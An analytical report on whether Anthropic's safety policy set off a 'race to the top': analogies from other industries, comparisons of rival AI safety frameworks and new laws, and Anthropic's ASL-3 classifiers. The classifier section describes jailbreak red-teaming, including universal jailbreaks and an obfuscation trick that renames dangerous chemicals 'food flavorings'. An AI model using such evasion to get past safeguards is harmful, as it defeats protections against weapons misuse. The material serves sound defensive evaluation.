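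Karnofsky thinks a slowdown would have been less valuable in the past than now, because people would not have done much with the extra time. If so, the same amount of acceleration does more harm in 2026 than it did in 2021. Finally, the formula counts only risk, so it leaves out any medical or economic benefits that arrive sooner.

### What supporters and critics accept as evidence

Supporters usually look for incremental improvements. Karnofsky counts changes inside Anthropic, such as stronger classifiers, which he and the company both credit to the policy, though he is unsure they were worth all the effort. He also counts new laws, because he thinks governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. By that measure, the strategy has partly succeeded. Some laws now require companies to have such policies, but in February 2026 Karnofsky did not think governments had come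 close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or pauses.

Critics give more weight to promises and incentives. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that dropping the pause commitment broke a meaningful promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Matuschak argued in 2023 that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, so any claim that they would resist needed an extended justification. Such critics would see another published framework as weak evidence and would be more persuaded if Anthropic or a rival made a decision that required a large sacrifice.

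Supporters and critics disagree partly because they use different baselines. Supporters compare Anthropic with the industry as it would be without the company, while many critics compare it with its promises or with what safety requires. Carlsmith makes both comparisons. He thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic in it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with what people know today.

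## Cases from other industries where one firm led on safety

Safety practices have spread from company to company in other industries, and researchers have had decades to measure some of the results. Volvo's seat belt and Google's deadline for fixing software flaws each began with a single company. The American chemical and nuclear industries instead set up joint programs. Those programs bear on a later step in Anthropic's argument, that companies become safer when they share a standard.

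### Volvo's seat belt

In the 1950s few people apart from racing drivers wore seat belts. The usual belt crossed only the lap and could cause severe internal injuries in a high-speed crash, according to *U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt*, a History.com article. Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer from the Swedish aviation industry, who took less than a year to design a belt that held the chest and lap. Other three-point belts already existed, but Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* calls Bohlin's the first practical one.

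Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, at first only in cars for its home market. By 1963 it was fitting front belts in all its cars and had decided to let any car maker use the design for free, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. Rivals that copied the design still had to pay for the belts themselves.

Volvo's own account, *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts*, says the belt could "very soon" be found in virtually every car worldwide. In the United States, seat belts became standard in all new cars only from 1968, according to SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention*, and by then federal rules required them.

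In 1967, Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75 percent. Lemelson-MIT credits the study with helping to inspire the American requirement, though the dates are so close that regulators had probably started work before they saw it. Still, Volvo had this crash evidence within eight years of introducing the belt.

Getting people to wear seat belts took even longer than getting belts into cars. In 1984, 25 years after Volvo's first belts, New York became the first American state to require adults to wear them. Volvo had shown that a good belt was practical, but it took laws to put belts in every new car and to get many people to use them.

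### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Favorable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent during the 1980s, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

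King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program made its members cleaner. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no minimum reduction in pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress, and could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

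King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers emergency rules, so one pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

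Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the program. So were larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members.

That last result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. But this version of the test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after the program began. The study is good evidence that membership did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

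Later data make it more likely that membership did harm. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, it raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants, after adjusting for which companies chose to join.

Even so, the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years King and Lenox studied. Progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the program achieved, and comparing Anthropic with OpenAI has the same problem.

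From 2005, the association required members to have outside auditors certify them. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit. One possible explanation for these results is that an auditor can confirm that a company has the right procedures even if its emissions are not falling.

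### Inspecting nuclear plants

After the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. A presidential commission had urged them to police their own standards. They also had a strong motive, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that the companies realized they were "hostages of each other".

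INPO sends teams of inspectors, many on loan from other plants, to examine each site. By 2010 a typical team had about 20 people and spent two weeks there. INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5, and once a year the industry's chief executives met in private to see everyone's grades. The head of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting.

INPO has no legal authority, according to the U.S. General Accounting Office's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, carries out its own inspections and can fine a company or revoke its license. The operators' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit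 a company's ability to get insurance.

INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania from 1984 on, including staff asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

In the early 1980s the industry's typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation exposure and accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven.

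These are INPO's own figures, and they do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator had joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was regulating the same plants. Operators also had a financial reason to keep their reactors running. Still, the inspections and penalties make it plausible that INPO caused a good part of the improvement.

The system depends on secrecy. INPO told the General Accounting Office that plants would be less candid if INPO published its evaluations. The office found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public might not have learned of those problems.

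### Google's 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software. Its researchers had previously let software makers decide when to make a flaw public. According to Project Zero (2019), many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed. The team therefore gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish the technical details whether or not they had fixed it.

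Google did not invent such deadlines, and other groups chose different ones. Sophos' *Google's Project Zero highlights patch quality with policy tweak* lists limits of 45 days for US CERT, a government cybersecurity team, and 120 days for the Zero Day Initiative, which also reports flaws to software makers.

The software makers responded quickly. Google (2015) reported that 85 percent of the first 154 fixes had arrived within 90 days. It also added a 14-day grace period for makers that were about to release a fix. By July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline and had published only 95 of them before users could get a fix. No law required this. The deadline covered Google's products too, and Schoen (2022) counted 60 reports to Google among the team's 376 between 2019 and 2021.

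These numbers probably overstate the gain in security. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so they may have sped up some fixes by delaying others.

The deadline worked differently from Volvo's example. Google could harm any software maker by publishing a flaw in its product, so the pressure did not depend on software makers admiring Google or worrying about losing recruits to it. Some objected that publication would help attackers. Project Zero replied that one flaw was seldom enough for an attack, and that turning a report into a working attack took considerable skill and money.

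AI has weakened that reply. In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that the pace of repair the old policy encouraged was "clearly insufficient". Large language models help attackers find flaws. They also help them work out the original flaw from a fix, so quickly that Silvanovich suggests assuming no delay between a fix and an attack. Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

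### What separated success from failure

The table compares the four cases with AI safety frameworks on four conditions that might help a safety practice spread.

| Case | Can outsiders see the practice? | Is it cheap to copy? | Who can punish laggards? | Do companies share the damage to reputation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's belt | Yes | Yes, the design was free | Governments, once they passed laws | Little |
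| Responsible Care | Poorly, though emissions were public | Yes on paper, no in practice | Almost nobody in the early years | Yes |
| INPO | Inspectors can, the public cannot | No | The regulator, the insurer and other operators | Yes |
| Google's deadline | Yes | Fairly, for a maker with enough engineers | Google, by publishing the flaw | Little |
| AI safety frameworks | The document yes, the work behind it only partly | The document yes, the strongest safeguards no | Customers, recruits and some governments | Probably, after a serious accident |

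The clearest difference between the cases is whether anyone could punish a firm that lagged. Someone could in the cases of seat belts, nuclear inspections and the software deadline, but not in the early years of Responsible Care. Four cases cannot prove a rule, but King reached a similar view from a wider set of programs. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programs rely on impartial checks and on outside pressure, either from campaign groups or from the threat of regulation.

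AI companies still mostly face the commercial penalties Amodei describes, although some laws now require large developers to publish a framework. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, "has a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO, and wants governments to make developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that could inspect them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but also points out that insurance has limits, since the operators of Three Mile Island had liability cover before the accident.

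A developer could also borrow Google's method by testing its rivals' public models and publishing dangerous failures after a fixed delay. This would pressure rivals without waiting for a law, but it would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

Companies can adopt a standard in name only, so it matters whether outsiders can see what they do in practice. King and Lenox could detect this in the chemical industry because the law made factories report their emissions. AI developers publish their frameworks, but there is no comparable public record of how close their models have come to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine, though the company writes them itself. Independent evaluators with access to a company's systems could do some of what INPO's inspectors do.

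A safety practice that is cheap to adopt spreads more easily, but companies have less reason to develop it. Trout argues that competing developers will spend too little on basic safety research because their rivals share the benefits. Volvo accepted the loss from sharing one design with its rivals, but a frontier developer that wanted to keep leading on safety would have to accept such losses repeatedly, as Amodei's account of interpretability suggests.

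A shared reputation prompted both the chemical and the nuclear programs, but it did not guarantee their success. Chemical companies could benefit from the better image without doing the work. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely. A company that cuts corners may gain customers immediately, while its rivals would share the harm from any later accident.

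### Where the comparison breaks down

The chemical and nuclear industries acted after disasters, and car makers had many crashes to study. AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened yet, so developers have much less evidence about which safeguards work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on domestic AI regulation are generally optimistic about adapting nuclear rules, such as requiring developers to prove that their risks are below a set limit. Such a rule needs a reasonably good estimate of the risk, which Anthropic's biological tests did not provide.

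The larger difference is that Anthropic also builds the hazardous technology, and its better models give rivals a reason to speed up. Volvo's belt did not make other companies' cars faster, so *b* in the previous section's formula was close to zero and almost any influence on rivals was a gain. INPO helped plants run for more of the year, but it did not set off a contest to build more dangerous reactors.

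Google's deadline is the closest case to Anthropic's, because Google also develops the kind of AI that made its old policy inadequate. Google responded by planning a shorter deadline, whereas Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The companies probably differed largely because a shorter deadline mostly burdens other software makers, while a pause would have burdened Anthropic itself.

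## Rival safety frameworks after September 2023

No developer had published a safety framework before September 2023. By December 2025, twelve had, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic counts this spread as a success of its race to the top, but other organizations were asking developers for frameworks at the same time, and some of the frameworks commit developers to very little.

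### From one framework to twelve

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says both companies acted "within a few months", which is accurate for OpenAI but understates the time Google DeepMind took. Google DeepMind's announcement, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, called the framework exploratory and set a target of early 2025 for fully implementing it.

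Google DeepMind may also have timed its publication for an AI summit in Seoul. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company was due to discuss the framework there the following week. At the summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

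Most of the other nine frameworks appeared around that deadline. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, published theirs in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 followed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February of that year and a final version in August.

All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so 12 of the 20 signatories had kept the promise to publish, some of them late. Six others, including France's Mistral AI and the American company Inflection AI, had published nothing by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had issued documents that METR does not count as frameworks for severe risks.

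The total does not seem to have grown much since. GovAI counted eleven frameworks besides Anthropic's in early 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June, covered only nine leading companies. It found published frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none at Mistral or the three Chinese developers it assessed.

### How the first three documents compare

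The first three frameworks all rest on if-then commitments and cover dangers such as help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves between servers without human help. The table compares the original versions.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | One safety level for the whole model | A score from low to critical in each category of risk | "Critical capability levels" in four areas |
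| Required safeguards | Set out in advance for ASL-3 | Whatever lowers the risk score far enough | Chosen in a plan once a model nears a threshold |
| Security of model weights | A defined standard for ASL-3 | Security tailored to models with high or critical risk | Graded levels, not tied to particular capabilities |
| Conditions for halting | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready | No release above medium risk, no further development above high | Put work on hold or take other steps, such as more precise tests |
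| Who decides | Board approves policy changes, and a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; the board can overrule them | Not specified |
| When to retest | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | After a doubling of effective compute | After a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Outside review | Outside experts help develop tests | Independent audits, at intervals OpenAI chooses | Still under exploration |

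Under its framework, OpenAI scored each kind of risk before and after safeguards, and would release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower. OpenAI could choose any safeguard that brought the score down, whereas Anthropic had said in advance what its ASL-3 safeguards must achieve. Anthropic's pause commitment was also stricter, since OpenAI could keep developing a model whose remaining risk was high as long as it did not release it.

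Google DeepMind kept the thresholds but left out most of the firm commitments. For example, its framework described several levels of security without promising to reach a particular level for each dangerous capability. The online post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* criticized the framework on these grounds. Later versions matched capabilities with recommended levels of security.

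Judging by their retesting rules, OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have adapted a shared idea rather than copied Anthropic's rules. All three companies measured progress in effective compute, but they chose different multiples. Google DeepMind's three-month interval matched Anthropic's original one, though three months is an obvious choice.

Anthropic may also have taken some ideas from its rivals. OpenAI defined its "high" level for weapons partly as help for anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. In 2023 Anthropic referred more generally to a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, but its later threshold, which covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds, is much closer to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in May 2024, five months before Anthropic added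 one.

Rivals have also put pressure on Anthropic. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticized Anthropic for concluding on weak evidence that a model was below its AI research threshold. This fits Amodei's hope that companies would build on one another's ideas, but it makes Anthropic one of several contributors rather than the sole leader.

### Other reasons the frameworks appeared

ARC Evals, now METR, worked directly on Anthropic's policy, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes as a collaboration between the two organizations. A week after Anthropic's policy, ARC Evals published its own proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which asked each developer to say what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. ARC Evals had already been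 consulting several parties about the idea, so it would almost certainly have published the proposal without Anthropic. But it did not build frontier models, so it needed a developer to go first, and Anthropic showed that a company competing at the frontier would accept such a policy.

The British government was also pressing developers for safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Wang and colleagues cite an overview that Meta prepared for the summit. OpenAI was already working on preparedness that autumn, so its December framework was probably not just a response to Anthropic.

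A footnote in the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites the British government's guidance, ARC Evals' proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework. Version 3.0, from September 2025, still cites all four organizations. When it announced the framework in 2024, the company said it was following "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term. The footnote is good evidence that Google DeepMind's staff knew Anthropic's policy and thought it relevant, but it does not show that Anthropic influenced them more than the others did.

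The claim that employees elsewhere used Anthropic's policy as "permission" to write their own still rests mainly on Amodei's word.

The Seoul commitments most directly explain why the later companies published frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the others had publicly promised to do so by a deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and had not published frameworks, though companies already inclined to publish would also have been more willing to sign. Anthropic can claim some indirect credit, because governments can more easily ask for a kind of document that already exists, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published examples by the time of the summit.

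Anthropic's policy probably made the first rival frameworks appear sooner and gave the companies writing them a concrete text to adapt. Such frameworks would probably have appeared even without Anthropic, because ARC Evals and the British government would still have been looking for a first adopter, and OpenAI was a plausible candidate.

### What the later frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 comparison shows how widely the main elements had spread. All twelve companies described safeguards for deploying models and some form of accountability. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave them for halting development.

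These counts measure whether a framework includes an element, not how demanding that element is. METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. One of xAI's conditions requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it otherwise states when pressured to lie. Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and focuses on more familiar harms, such as malware and child sexual exploitation.

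In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, tried to measure the strength of the commitments. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company had stated the maximum risk it would accept. On each criterion, a framework got 0 percent if it did not mention the subject and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. One researcher proposed each score, and two others checked it.

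Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a standard from industries that have managed serious risks for decades.

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute instead had a panel of seven experts review evidence about the companies. It then averaged the letter grades from those who assessed the frameworks. The table shows the results for the five companies that both studies covered and that had published a framework.

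| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two studies disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, partly because Stelling and colleagues looked only at the wording of the frameworks. Meta gave more detail about how its models could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary language. The studies also assessed different versions of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, which still contained the pause commitment.

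Stelling and colleagues also combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. If a race to the top were strongly pushing companies to match one another's best practices, the typical company would probably score closer to 51 percent. But most of the frameworks were less than a year old when the study came out, and a single set of scores cannot show whether the gap was closing.

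The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Rivals had also not adopted several of Anthropic's most distinctive governance commitments. No other company had a dedicated executive responsible for carrying out its framework or a clear oversight body besides its board, and none had promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns. These features do not depend on unsolved technical problems, so rivals could have copied them.

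Companies other than the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) earned the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42, for instance, promised annual outside audits of its compliance with its framework. The leaders had not adopted many of these practices, which casts some doubt on Amodei's view that a company at the front has more influence. Stelling and colleagues offer the alternative explanation that companies with weaker models can make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

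### Promises and practice

In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. The clearest example is xAI. It had promised to share the results of its safety tests, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also scored above the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI had also replaced a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

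Google DeepMind weakened parts of its framework too. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but version 3.0 referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the three named internal councils that would review decisions with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes do not prove a company's internal practice got worse. But Google DeepMind did not explain them, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards.

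OpenAI's original framework provided for a team to look for new categories of risk. By 2025, none of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent for committing to look for risks they had not already identified. OpenAI's framework also lets the company's leaders accept risks that remain after its safety group has given advice. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that outside testers had finished testing an OpenAI model only after it had been in broad use inside the company for a period. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so others may have done the same or worse.

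The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing only partly supports this. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy may encourage rivals to go further, but it did not start the retreat, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both already added clauses that took competitors' behavior into account. In September 2025 Google DeepMind also wrote that the industry as a whole would have to adopt its recommended security for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic took a similar position on its own strictest security standard five months later.

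Even so, the frameworks have some substance. The institute's 2026 index separately grades how companies assess risk, based on the tests they carry out rather than their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−. All four companies without a framework got an F. The three leaders test versions of their models that do not refuse harmful requests, which gives a better idea of what the models can do. They also work with outside testers and pay people who find certain flaws.

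This pattern does not prove that writing a framework made the companies test more, because a company that takes the risks seriously is more likely to do both. The leaders' testing also has large gaps. None of the nine companies ran trials with people to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its tests.

### From voluntary framework to legal duty

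California became the first American state to require developers to publish safety frameworks when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, which were also common topics in the voluntary frameworks. They must also report to a state agency on their risk assessments, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

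New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires developers to have a safety framework. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send their frameworks to the AI Office.

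The European code keeps more of the original if-then idea than California's law does. A company that signs the code agrees to set measurable levels of risk and to proceed with a model only if the risk is acceptable. California requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model, but does not require it to stop if they are inadequate. The requirement to stop would have been the most burdensome part of Anthropic's 2023 policy for a developer.

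Anthropic can reasonably claim some credit for these laws. CSIS finds that bills close to existing industry practice passed, while the most demanding ones failed. Anthropic had hoped that laws would follow industry practice in this way. It also published a proposal in 2025 to guide legislators, and it endorsed SB 53.

But California's SB 53 also followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic's policy probably made the laws easier to write and harder for the industry to call impractical, but without it lawmakers could still have drawn on METR's work, the Seoul commitments and other companies' frameworks.

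If laws follow industry practice, weak frameworks can also lead to weak laws. Companies that already publish enough detail in their model cards can meet some of California's reporting duties without publishing anything new, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. The law does prevent a company from abandoning its framework altogether, and a company risks a fine of up to $1 million each time it breaks its own rules. But that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties, and what counts as a violation is still unclear. Because each company writes the rules it must obey, the fine may even encourage vaguer promises.

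Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues considered it less comprehensive than version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The California law therefore seems to bind Anthropic mainly to the narrower framework, which leaves the company freer to change the Responsible Scaling Policy, even though that policy was supposed to set the example.

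Lawmakers have begun to go further than most of the companies. New York and California dropped proposals for mandatory outside evaluation before finalizing their laws, but Illinois kept that requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026.

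## Rivals' biological safeguards after May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each reported that a new model might pose a biological danger or described safeguards against that danger. Such safeguards cost money to run and annoy some customers, so they are a better test of the race to the top than published frameworks. But the companies were building similar models, so each might have independently encountered the same danger at about the same time.

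### What Anthropic activated

Anthropic had expected to need stronger safeguards soon. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that ASL-2 safeguards were enough but warned that later models might need more. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to biological weapons. Some outside experts who tested Opus 4 told Anthropic that the model's performance was different in kind from that of any other they had tried.

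Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out" the need for the stronger safeguards, which was reason enough to use them under its policy. It could return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was less dangerous than feared. In a shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company added that starting early would give it time to refine the safeguards before it needed them.

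The security half of ASL-3 involved more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the model's weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A large model's weights are large files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to be caught.

The other half was meant to stop users from getting help with weapons. Experts had told Anthropic that making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps, and that a model would be most useful to someone who could question it repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", methods of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards on one question after another. It did not try to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin.

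### How safeguard classifiers work

Anthropic first writes a set of rules, called a constitution, about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes many sample requests and answers of both kinds, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these samples. Once in use, the classifiers check the user's requests and the model's answers and can stop an answer before it is finished, so an attacker has to get past them as well as the model.

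Anthropic first tested a prototype in a contest that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved version, which Anthropic opened to the public for a week. It withstood attacks for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions in the new test, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. Participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have.

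Some attackers beat this version by hiding the meaning of an answer. For example, they told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the output looked innocent on its own. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. The new classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, but running it on every conversation raised computing costs by 50 percent.

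Anthropic reduced the computation its classifiers needed by adding a lightweight first check. As a model writes, it produces internal numbers that partly reflect whether a request is harmful. A simple probe uses these numbers, which the model has to compute anyway, to pick out suspicious conversations, and only those go to the more computationally demanding classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on this design, reports that it cuts computation by a factor of 40.

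The table gives the main results for both generations. The later figures come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First generation, February 2025 | Second generation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 automated attempts, down from 86% without classifiers | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
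| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The figures for attacks come from very different tests. The automated attempts in 2025 included many of the most effective attacks then known, while the later figure covers every attempt testers made in 1,700 hours, most of which were probably weak. All the figures come from Anthropic itself. Still, they show that a company can now run this kind of filter with almost no extra computing.

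Attackers who get past the safeguards may also get worse answers. Some jailbreaks cut a model's score on very difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent. Others reduced it less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

### What the rivals did

The main events of 2025 happened close together.

| Date in 2025 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
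| February 3 | Anthropic | Publishes its research on classifiers |
| February 24 | Anthropic | Warns, on releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that later models may need ASL-3 |
| February 25 | OpenAI | Forecasts that its models will soon reach its High threshold in biology |
| April 16 | OpenAI | Releases o3 with a monitor for biological risk |
| May 22 | Anthropic | Activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |
| June 18 | OpenAI | Sets out its plan for models with High capability in biology |
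| July 17 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High |
| August 1 | Google DeepMind | Reports an early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Treats GPT-5's reasoning model as High |
| August 20 | xAI | Describes filters for Grok 4 |

OpenAI made its forecast in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report on a tool that carries out long research tasks on the web. OpenAI rated the tool's biological risk as medium, but wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and that it was therefore investing more in safeguards.

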